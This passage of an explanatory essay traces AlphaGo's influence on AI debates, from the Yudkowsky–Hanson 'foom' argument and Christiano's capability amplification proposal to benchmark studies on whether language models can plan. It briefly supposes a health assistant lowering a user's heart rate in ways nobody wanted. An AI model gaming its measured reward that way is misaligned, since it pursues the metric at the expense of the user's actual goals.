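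He also argued that human ability covers only a narrow band of the possible range, so a program passes through it quickly. Early in the match he tweeted that a 3–2 score for either side would surprise him most. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had been exactly Lee's equal that week. The 4–1 result was consistent with this. After the second game he had also written that people could no longer spot the program's mistakes. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated this claim, and he settled on describing the program as "superhuman with bugs".

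AlphaGo Zero then gave Yudkowsky a stronger example, which he discussed in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as the main barrier to rapid gains, but AlphaGo Zero was built without centuries of Go openings and tactics and played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky recalled his line from the debate, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that even a narrow program should not have improved like this if progress depended on many firms and a lot of specialised knowledge. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

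AlphaGo Master started from human games and still came close to AlphaGo Zero in DeepMind's own tests, so leaving out human games was not the main reason AlphaGo Zero got so strong. AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games in three days, which no human player could do.

Yudkowsky originally argued, in part, that because people use much the same cortex for Go as for other things, a method that captures a player's feel for the board might have captured something basic to intelligence. In *AlphaGo*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter objected that this "proves too much". Chess players have the same kind of cortex as Go players, so when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess, someone could have said that searching large spaces of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only the heuristics needed work. Learned evaluation did eventually apply much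 more widely than search had, but no one could have known that from Go alone.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that a small team with a secret can sometimes improve one product dramatically, but nations grow by pooling a huge number of mostly small innovations. He thought an AI able to do nearly every kind of mental work would resemble a nation more than a product like a Go program.

Hanson also pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was a good new one, but software usually solves a problem by combining many such tools, and managing the combination is most of the work. He saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, or even close to it. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

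Much of this disagreement was about whether a broad system has to be complicated. One reader of the exchange suggested that it would favour Yudkowsky if AI systems kept getting more capable for years without getting more complex. Language models have come close to doing this. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, rereading Yudkowsky's 2017 post some years later, thought many of the same things applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. A simple standard network with a great deal of computing power had outperformed many kinds of specialised programs without further training for each task.

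Hanson was wrong about complexity, and his forecast of centuries now looks far too long. Yudkowsky's other expectations were less accurate. Language models learned from the human record, which AlphaGo Zero had discarded. Several companies have built models of similar strength, so no single insight has put one firm far ahead for long. Language models have spent years doing some things better than most people and other things worse, rather than passing through the human range in a week. No project has overtaken the rest of the world, an event Hanson had called unlikely.

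### What Mitchell and Marcus thought was missing

Mitchell's complaint that AlphaGo could not generalise even to a similar game was about the trained program. She told Johnson, in the article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, that people recognise patterns on Go boards, in faces and in language, and "even patterns of patterns". Her remark implied that more successes like AlphaGo would only produce more specialised programs. That is what happened with programs trained by self-play. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each one.

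She was also right that AlphaGo needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. Language models need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but once trained, they can often do a new task after a handful of examples. Nothing about AlphaGo suggested this in 2016.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a more detailed case. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate. He described any thinking system with the formula

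cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for the algorithms it starts with, r for its built-in ways of representing things, k for its built-in knowledge and e for its experience. A blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to it, leaving everything else to e.

AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also built in the board's symmetries and used convolutional layers, which look for the same pattern at every point, so the network doesn't have to relearn a shape for each corner. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no tree search, no rules and no game-specific representation beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Gary Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried that program on Go and not reported the failure, though he had no evidence of this. In his view, AlphaGo demonstrated "the power of building in the right stuff".

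Marcus called AlphaGo a hybrid, with learned networks inside a classical search, and said this was close to the kind of design he had been recommending. He expected the same machinery to work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but to work less well on tasks less like them. He thought those tasks would need other built-in parts, such as operations on syntactic trees for language, geometric primitives for three-dimensional scenes, and a theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think) for forming coalitions.

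In an October 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, Marcus listed ten things that AI would probably need from the start, including representations of objects, causality and operations over variables. LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate.

MuZero was the first test of Marcus's expectation that a program able to play both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. It played both with one algorithm and didn't use the rules when it searched ahead. But it kept the tree search, so Marcus was partly right.

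Marcus was wrong about language, the bigger test of his forecast. Later language models learned to write grammatical sentences by predicting text, without built-in operations on syntactic trees. Every learning system needs some built-in structure, and these models have it too, but much the same structure has worked for poetry, computer code and conversation. Marcus had expected each kind of task to have its own requirements.

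### Counting the hardware

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, published his assessment the day before the first game against Lee. He thought people were comparing two different things, a small program on modest hardware and a large team's program on an enormous cluster. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, pulled the hardware figures out of DeepMind's paper. Together with the ratings for the same programs, they come to this:

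| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | Slightly under 48 | None | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 | About 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, full single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The largest version that DeepMind tested had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength.

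Brundage called the smallest version of AlphaGo only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. This understates its strength, since its lead of about 270 Elo points over Crazy Stone predicts a score of 83% against that program. But he was right that the headline comparison combined the effects of better ideas and more hardware. Adding seven graphics chips to the same computer raised AlphaGo's rating by nearly 700 points, though further hardware brought smaller gains.

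He also adjusted for effort, since AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people while one or two people at Facebook were building a rival program. The Facebook program had already risen two or three amateur grades in a few months by using neural networks, so Go programs were improving quickly before AlphaGo became public.

The forecasts Brundage collected support him. In 2011 a programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, extended the trend in playing strength and concluded that programs would pass the best humans in four years; they took five. The poker researcher Michael Bowling, asked about a year before the Lee match, said five years at most. Coulom, who knew Go programs as well as anyone, guessed ten years in 2014. Brundage conceded that progress slowed after 2011 and that Yamashita might have picked a later date if he had redone the calculation in 2015, so Yamashita's accuracy was partly luck.

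Brundage then made his own extrapolation from DeepMind's tests, which had used two seconds a move. He extended the curve of rating against graphics chips to the equivalent of five minutes a move, which gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He didn't claim much for this, remarking only that "naive models often beat no models". He used the same approach for Atari that spring, drawing linear and exponential trends through the best program's scores.

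The version that played Lee turned out to be rated well above 3,500 Elo even with only five seconds a move, so improvements to the program and newer chips had helped more than Brundage's curve would suggest. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version on far fewer chips, but this doesn't rule out the hardware explanation, because most of the computing had moved from playing to training.

Brundage expected future breakthroughs to look less sudden to anyone who tracked computing power, data and effort. He also thought that researchers had found "general approaches for building narrow systems" but were not necessarily close to building general ones. That would take transfer, using what a system has learned on one task to do another, and there had not yet been a breakthrough in transfer comparable to AlphaGo. He asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a highly competent language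 assistant, trained partly on its massive datasets, and found the question difficult to answer. Such assistants were in wide use within seven years, though OpenAI's ChatGPT, not Google's assistant, made them popular. Of the people who wrote about AlphaGo at the time, Brundage came closest to guessing where the general systems would come from, though he only put it as a question.

### What the recipe achieved outside games

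DeepMind tried to apply the combination of search and learned networks to other problems. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, lists the results in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). The MuZero approach improved rate control for video compression at YouTube, which decides how many bits to spend on each part of a video, by about 4%. It improved memory allocation on chips by a similar amount. Versions that DeepMind specialised for one problem improved chip layout, matrix multiplication, and sorting and hashing routines by 5–30%. DeepMind also specialised a version, AlphaProof, for olympiad mathematics.

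To use the method on matrix multiplication, DeepMind had to turn the problem into a game. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2-by-2 matrices that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaTensor played a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to a scheme and the goal is to complete a correct scheme in as few moves as possible. It found a scheme with 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic modulo 2, which uses only the numbers 0 and 1.

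AlphaDev treated sorting similarly. Each move added one machine instruction to a program, and the score depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. It found a routine for sorting three numbers that used 17 instructions instead of the standard 18. Saving one instruction matters because programs that sort long lists call these short routines many times.

These are useful improvements, and a few per cent of YouTube's traffic is a lot of data. But someone first had to find each problem and restate it with a fixed set of moves, a fast way to try them and a numerical score for the result.

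Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, makes larger claims for AlphaGo. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms, among its results. Dean doesn't think either descends from AlphaGo conceptually, despite the names. She is right about AlphaFold, which predicts a structure directly and plays no games against itself. AlphaEvolve is a closer call because it does search, by having language models propose changes to a program and keeping those that score well, but it has no value network or game tree. Hassabis also says the match gave DeepMind confidence, recalling that he knew the moment they won that the technology was ready for science. That may well be true, but it concerns what the team decided to do next and doesn't show that AlphaGo's method works in biology.

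Hassabis still expects AlphaGo's method to matter for general AI. He thinks general AI will require combining AlphaGo's search and planning with specialised tools and the world models in Gemini, Google's large language model.

### Why the broad systems came from text

The most direct explanation of why self-play didn't lead to general AI comes from two of its advocates, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who developed the learning method behind TD-Gammon. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes an "era of simulation" in which programs learned backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft and much else by trial and error. All of these were closed problems with one precisely defined reward. The programs never went on to solve open-ended problems, where it is unclear what counts as winning.

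Training on text avoided this problem, because a network can learn to predict the next word of anything people have written without a simulator or a definition of success. The resulting models were worse than AlphaZero at any one game but could attempt almost any task that people write about, and researchers largely dropped learning from experience in favour of them. Learned networks turned out to be general, as Yudkowsky's side had hoped, but most of that generality came from the breadth of the human data they were trained on, and AlphaGo Zero was famous for learning without human data.

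Silver and Sutton thought that the move from self-play to imitating people had left AI with much less scope to discover things people don't know. AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, had found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

### Christiano's use of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's training depends on the fact that every game has a winner. Most questions that people care about have no such clear outcome. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in October 2017 to keep the program's training loop, in which a network learns to copy the choices of its own search, but to put human-like judgement where the tree search had been. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes it roughly as follows:

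1. Train a weak policy, A, to predict what the whole system will eventually decide in a given situation.
2. Call A many times to reach a better decision than one call would give. For example, A could break a question into parts, answer each part, and use the answers to settle the original question.
3. Train A to give that better decision directly, without the extra steps.
4. Repeat, using the improved A.

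Christiano calls step 2 amplification, and in AlphaGo Zero tree search performs it. He wanted to use amplification for safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, and nobody knows how to write one. His scheme needs only a way to improve a system's judgement without changing its aims. He didn't think tree search would be suitable, since a powerful search for a simple goal in the real world could easily lead to harm. But if a system already aimed to do what people intend, letting it think longer might make it more capable and better behaved.

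A commenter on the post pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Go. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players are terrible, so the program always gets some information from outside its own opinions. A system that breaks a question into parts and consults itself about each one gets no such signal. A reply granted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable. AlexMennen (2018) added in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people don't usually distinguish between how capable a Go program is and whether it has the right goal, but that this distinction is essential for Christiano's purpose.

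Yudkowsky was blunter in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, saying he could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme works, and that answers to one of his objections seemed to make others worse. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei later tested the loop on algorithmic problems, building a training signal from solutions to easier subproblems, with no external reward. The experiment tested whether the method can learn. Because algorithmic problems have definite answers, it provided little evidence about whether a system's intentions would survive many rounds of amplification on questions that people cannot judge.

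### The case for a return to experience

For tasks that have no win or loss to learn from, as a game does, Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn from the effects of their actions in the world instead of from human judgement. They expect learning from experience to become central to AI again and eventually to far exceed the use of human data. Their two main reasons are that human text good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that a system that learns from people's approval cannot get past what those people can recognise as good.

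Move 37 illustrates the second reason, although Silver and Sutton don't use it as an example. Strong human players would hardly ever have chosen the move, and most commentators first took it for a mistake. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo only to make moves that expert judges approved of, it would probably not have played Move 37. Self-play training instead rewarded AlphaGo for winning, whatever an expert would have thought of its moves.

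They propose replacing approval with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the system acted. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A network would combine such signals to suit the user's stated goal and adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. They also want a system to build a model of how the world responds to its actions, much as MuZero did for games, and to plan with it. The health assistant might predict how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep, and compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a podcast.

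The obvious difficulty is slow feedback. DeepMind could train AlphaGo on millions of self-play games because a computer finishes a game in moments. A health assistant has to wait weeks or months to learn whether its advice worked, and it gets one attempt with each user at each point in their life. Practising inside a learned model would be faster, but the practice would only be as good as the model. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator and concludes that a system must keep learning all the time.

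Choosing what to measure is also hard. A person can have a lower resting heart rate without being healthier, and a system that tries to lower it may do so in ways nobody wanted. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from the user to address this, which reintroduces human judgement and the problem Christiano was trying to solve.

Both men have since started companies to try it. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He estimates that language models provide about a quarter of what intelligence requires. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game programs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors value the company at $5 billion.

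## The view that language models cannot plan because they do not search

Training on text gave language models broad abilities but nothing like AlphaGo's tree search. Several prominent researchers therefore think the models cannot plan. They argue that planning requires comparing where different choices lead, while a language model only ever picks the next piece of text. Test results supported this view in 2023, but later results have counted against it.

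### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one forward pass, it takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The software running the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The model can't go back and delete a token, though it can write that an earlier step was wrong.

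A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, much as AlphaGo's policy network assigned probabilities to possible Go moves. A model that writes out its most likely tokens therefore resembles AlphaGo with the search switched off, which was a far weaker player. Critics call this evaluation without search, because the model scores its options directly and never generates and compares several continuations. Most of them also assumed that the model does not look ahead within a single forward pass, an assumption researchers have since begun to test.

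In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a mostly admiring study of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They listed a lack of planning among its main weaknesses and blamed the way it generates text. For example, they asked it for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards. A person would have thought about the last line before writing the first.

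Bubeck and colleagues found the same thing in arithmetic. When GPT-4 had to add two products of single-digit numbers, such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, and answered at once, it was right 58% of the time. When the prompt told it to write out the intermediate steps first, it got every problem right, even with numbers up to 40. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, but not reliably in the one or two tokens of an immediate answer. They thought the model needed something like slow, deliberate thinking to oversee its fast output, and they weren't sure that more training of the same kind would supply it.

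### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argued for a different design before ChatGPT existed. It describes a system that can either respond directly to what it perceives or use a model of the world to predict where several action sequences would lead, score the predicted outcomes, and carry out the best sequence. The second way is search with a learned model, much like MuZero's. LeCun thinks language models can act only in the first way. When Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, published an essay in autumn 2026 arguing that language models don't reason, LeCun praised it and said that real reasoning has to involve search, according to the Chinese news site Sina Tech (新浪科技) in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026).

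His other argument is arithmetical. Each token carries some chance, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is still correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens stays correct about 90% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The selective chess programs of the 1970s had the same problem with their screening tests.

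LeCun's formula is right if the error rate e stays the same and no mistake can be repaired, but neither has to be true. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice an error and start again before answering, and e has fallen a lot as models have improved. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator-scheduling problem. To have at least a 50% chance of writing that many steps correctly, a model can't make more than about one mistake in 2,500 steps. The formula shows how reliable a model has to be for long tasks, but it doesn't limit how reliable a model can become.

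### Kambhampati's blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, tested the critics' view in a way that others could repeat. He recalled in Communications of the ACM that claims about reasoning in language models were mostly anecdotal in the summer of 2022, so his group tried GPT-3 on the kind of problems that planning programs solve in competitions. The results contradicted the anecdotes. The group turned the problems into a benchmark called PlanBench and repeated the tests as new models came out.

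Its best-known task is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) sets out the rules. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has something on top of it.

Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver might clear A and put it on B first, since that is part of the goal. But B still has to go on C, and now A is in the way. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. To find this plan, the solver has to recognize that B must go on C before A goes on B.

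Kambhampati attributed the poor scores to "approximate retrieval". He argued that language models produce text resembling their training data, which for a familiar kind of problem is often close to a correct answer. He concluded that the scores should collapse if the same problems looked unfamiliar. In PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld, the prompt therefore renames everything, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that the renaming removes the verbal cues but doesn't change the effects of any action. It doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which never uses the meanings of the names.

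Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to a range of models. Each version had 600 problems with three to five blocks, and these are the numbers solved when the prompt contained no worked example:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
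| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (a conventional planner) | 600 | 600 |

The models listed above o1-preview in the table behaved as Kambhampati expected. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back into blocks, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the problems, although it was good at translating.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. This means that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. To check that o1-preview hadn't seen the disguised problems before, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings for names. It solved 224 of the 600 new problems, while earlier models had solved none.

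But it solved only about 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks. When the group altered 100 problems so that no plan could work, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. It cost $42.12 per hundred problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

Kambhampati's group called o1 a new kind of system, an "approximate reasoner" rather than an approximate retriever. They guessed that it might work like AlphaGo, with chains of thought as the moves. They still preferred an LLM-Modulo system, in which a language model proposes plans until one passes a check by a separate program that never accepts an invalid plan. This is a simple kind of search outside the model. Ordinary language models had reached 82% on some of the block problems this way, and Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues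 (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that a checker improved o1 as well.

### Longer plans and random names

PlanBench's block problems were easy by the standards of planning research, since none needed more than 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, including some with up to 477 blocks and some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers, and checked every plan with a validation program. The language models worked without tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

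Corrêa and colleagues also made a disguised version in which random strings replaced every name. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solver got right:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

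A Google language model solved more ordinary problems than a leading search program and only three fewer disguised ones. This result contradicts the general claim that language models can't plan. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that language models can't plan unless they are reasoning models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 ordinary problems and no disguised ones, roughly as expected from Kambhampati's account of retrieval.

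Memory could still be helping Gemini, because its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains even under random names. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain much of its score, though. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the domains it never recognised.

A correct plan doesn't prove that the model searched for it, however. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every tower apart, put all the blocks on the table, and built the goal from there. This recipe works for any number of blocks and takes at most four actions per block, without comparing alternatives. The model still has to know the recipe and keep track of hundreds of blocks, but Blocksworld is a poor test of look-ahead unless the task requires the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for shortest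 plans, and they think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding them.

The results varied by domain. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can leave a crate stuck for good, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22, as one would expect if the model looked ahead less well. But in Floortile, where robots can trap themselves behind tiles they have painted, Gemini won 25 to 21. It also won easily in domains with repetitive plans, such as making sandwiches for children, and lost badly in one about planning routes for planetary rovers. Gemini used far more computing power than the planners, which typically solved a problem in seconds on one processor core.

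### Apple's Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) describes tests on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did better than reasoning models given the same amount of computation. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, both failed completely, and the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought than on easier puzzles, although they had room for more.

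One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the results added force to Kambhampati's critique and his own. In his view, even the newest reasoning models couldn't reliably reason beyond the kinds of problem they had trained on. He has kept to this position, and argues in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* that language models aren't the right answer and the industry should look at alternatives.

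*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude, made three objections to the study. The models had to list every move, and for large puzzles the list was longer than they could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study counted a model as wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

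The objection about length holds only for the largest puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The table is based on ten tokens per move and, in the last column, a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
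| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The models in the study could write between 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, so none could have listed the moves for 15 discs. But the Claude model that Apple tested was already failing most puzzles with eight discs. Those take 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, so lack of space doesn't explain that failure.

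Judging by the last column, the collapse in accuracy may have a simpler explanation than a limit on reasoning. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so by LeCun's formula a model with a small, constant error rate per move goes from mostly right to almost always wrong within a few discs. A model that could check its work could lower that error rate, but in 2025 the models evidently checked badly.

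Apple's test also provides little evidence about search. An optimal player of the Tower of Hanoi moves the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns between makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. Like the rule for Nim, this procedure requires no look-ahead. The puzzle measures whether a model can carry out a long procedure without making a mistake. Failing at this is a serious weakness in a system that people want to use for long tasks, but adding a tree search would not be the natural way to fix it.

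### Graepel's three complaints

*MIT Technology Review* published Graepel's essay "Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason" when models were already doing well on tests like these. According to 新浪科技, he starts with Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which he credits to AlphaGo's search rather than its intuition. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and says AlphaGo had both while a language model has only the first. He accepts that chain of thought brings real gains, especially in mathematics and programming, but says it is the same next-token prediction running for longer, with no separate mechanism for reasoning.

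He makes three criticisms. A language model keeps no explicit record of what it believes, how confident it is, or which questions are open, so nobody can inspect its beliefs or update them as evidence arrives. Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are mixed together in the same weights. And its chain of thought is often an explanation invented afterwards, when the model reached the answer another way. He argues that people in medicine or engineering need to find out which step went wrong, and they can't do that with an invented explanation.

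David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied on X that all three complaints also apply to people, and asked whether he could reason by this standard. Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided. They do much better with pen and paper, and better still when they strictly follow the scientific method, because structure protects them from their own biases. Duvenaud said this seemed to mean that language models could reason too with similar tools, and asked whether that was Graepel's plan.

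Graepel's design uses language models to suggest steps, operate tools, and help judge whether evidence supports a claim. Both men think a neural network does better with an external structure. They disagree about whether what the network does without it should be called reasoning, which is a smaller disagreement than the essay's title implies. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) made a related point in response to the Apple study, arguing that people know little about the mechanisms of either brains or neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also says the science is far from settled.

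A system could also find a correct plan every time and still be open to all three complaints, so they are not about ability. They apply partly to AlphaGo too. Its search tree was an explicit record of what it had considered, and the tree determined its move. But its knowledge of Go was in the weights of its networks, and nobody could inspect the value network to see why it rated a position highly. Graepel has a good argument that hospitals should want systems they can audit, but that is no reason to expect systems without an audit trail to fail at planning.

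Another critic told Graepel that language models already do too many things well for the argument to matter. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one choose his medical treatment. The critic conceded "not yet" but blamed current training methods, not the architecture. By then, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, but people can check the answers in mathematics, so this doesn't fully meet Graepel's challenge.

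### Metis Reasoning

Graepel left Google DeepMind in summer 2026 to build the alternative. He calls his London company, Metis Reasoning, "a generalisation of AlphaGo" (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*).

The system records which claims it has confirmed, doubts, or has ruled out, and which questions are open. It reasons through actions that change this record, such as drawing a conclusion, splitting a question into parts, or running an experiment. Constantin (2026) adds in *Ex-DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel launches London AI lab Metis Reasoning* that a separate judge accepts a new claim only when the evidence supports it, and that the system picks each step by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a machine has broken down and four causes are equally likely. A test that splits them two and two removes one bit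 of uncertainty, and a test that identifies the cause removes two, so the system would run the second test if both required the same resources.

The record corresponds to AlphaGo's search tree, and the expected drop in uncertainty corresponds to its evaluation. The end of the game, with its clear winner, has no obvious counterpart. Metis's judge has to decide whether evidence supports a claim, partly with the help of a language model whose judgement Graepel doesn't trust on its own. Christiano's scheme for amplifying a system's judgement also lacked a clear outcome like a win or loss. In science an experiment can sometimes provide one, which may be why Graepel wants the system to choose experiments.

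Graepel told Butcher that the company has a prototype that can reason about scientific problems at PhD level, but it has published no independent benchmarks.

### Two forecasts

The critics predicted that a language model would stay unable to plan unless someone added a search module to it. Hassabis, who was building language models, made a similar prediction, that adding AlphaGo's methods to them would bring the next big advance. Both could be right, but a language model that learned to plan without a search module would refute the critics and only cast doubt on Hassabis's forecast.

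A model that solved new and disguised planning problems about as well as dedicated planners, without tools or an outside search program, would be evidence against the critics. As far as anyone outside Google can tell, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this. Corrêa and colleagues switched off its tools but couldn't see how Google runs it. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case because its developers published the weights, so anyone can run it without an outside search program. It solved 157 of the 360 problems, well short of the planners but far more than GPT-4.1, which solved 20.

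Critics can reply that reasoning models succeed because they search within their chains of thought. That may be true, but it would mean that language models can learn to search, which the critics thought they couldn't do. The critics would have to limit their forecast to models that answer immediately, for which it has held up well.

In June 2023, Hassabis told *Wired* that Google's Gemini, then in training, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. AlphaGo's strengths included tree search and reinforcement learning, and he didn't say how much of each he meant. The first Gemini models showed little sign of either. On PlanBench's ordinary block problems, Gemini 1 Pro solved 3 of 600 without an example in the prompt, the lowest score of any model Valmeekam and colleagues tested.

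A large gain in planning made without any of AlphaGo's methods would count against his view. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is not a clear example, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason, and AlphaGo also used reinforcement learning. If he meant tree search in particular, the evidence is less favourable to him, because DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly without it.

Tree search is much harder to apply to text than to Go. With 100,000 possible tokens at each step, there are ten billion ways to continue a text by only two tokens, more than the number of ways to play the next four plies in Go. Researchers therefore make each branch a whole step of reasoning. Tree of Thoughts, for example, has the model write several possible next steps, scores them, and continues from the most promising ones. *PlanU* (2025) reports that on Blocksworld, Tree of Thoughts beat plain chain of thought, a method using MCTS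 beat Tree of Thoughts, and PlanU's own planning method did best. PlanU's method also did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, so adding search can still help a model that writes out its reasoning. But Blocksworld has exact rules, which make a partial plan much easier to score than half of a legal argument.

In an interview with CMSWire, Hassabis said that general AI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named better long-term reasoning and planning among the things still missing. Graepel made a bolder forecast. He told Butcher that more scaling will "never" produce a reasoning trace that people can trust, and that systems like his could eventually replace all existing AI. He expects to have a version of his system ready for outside testers between January and April 2027.

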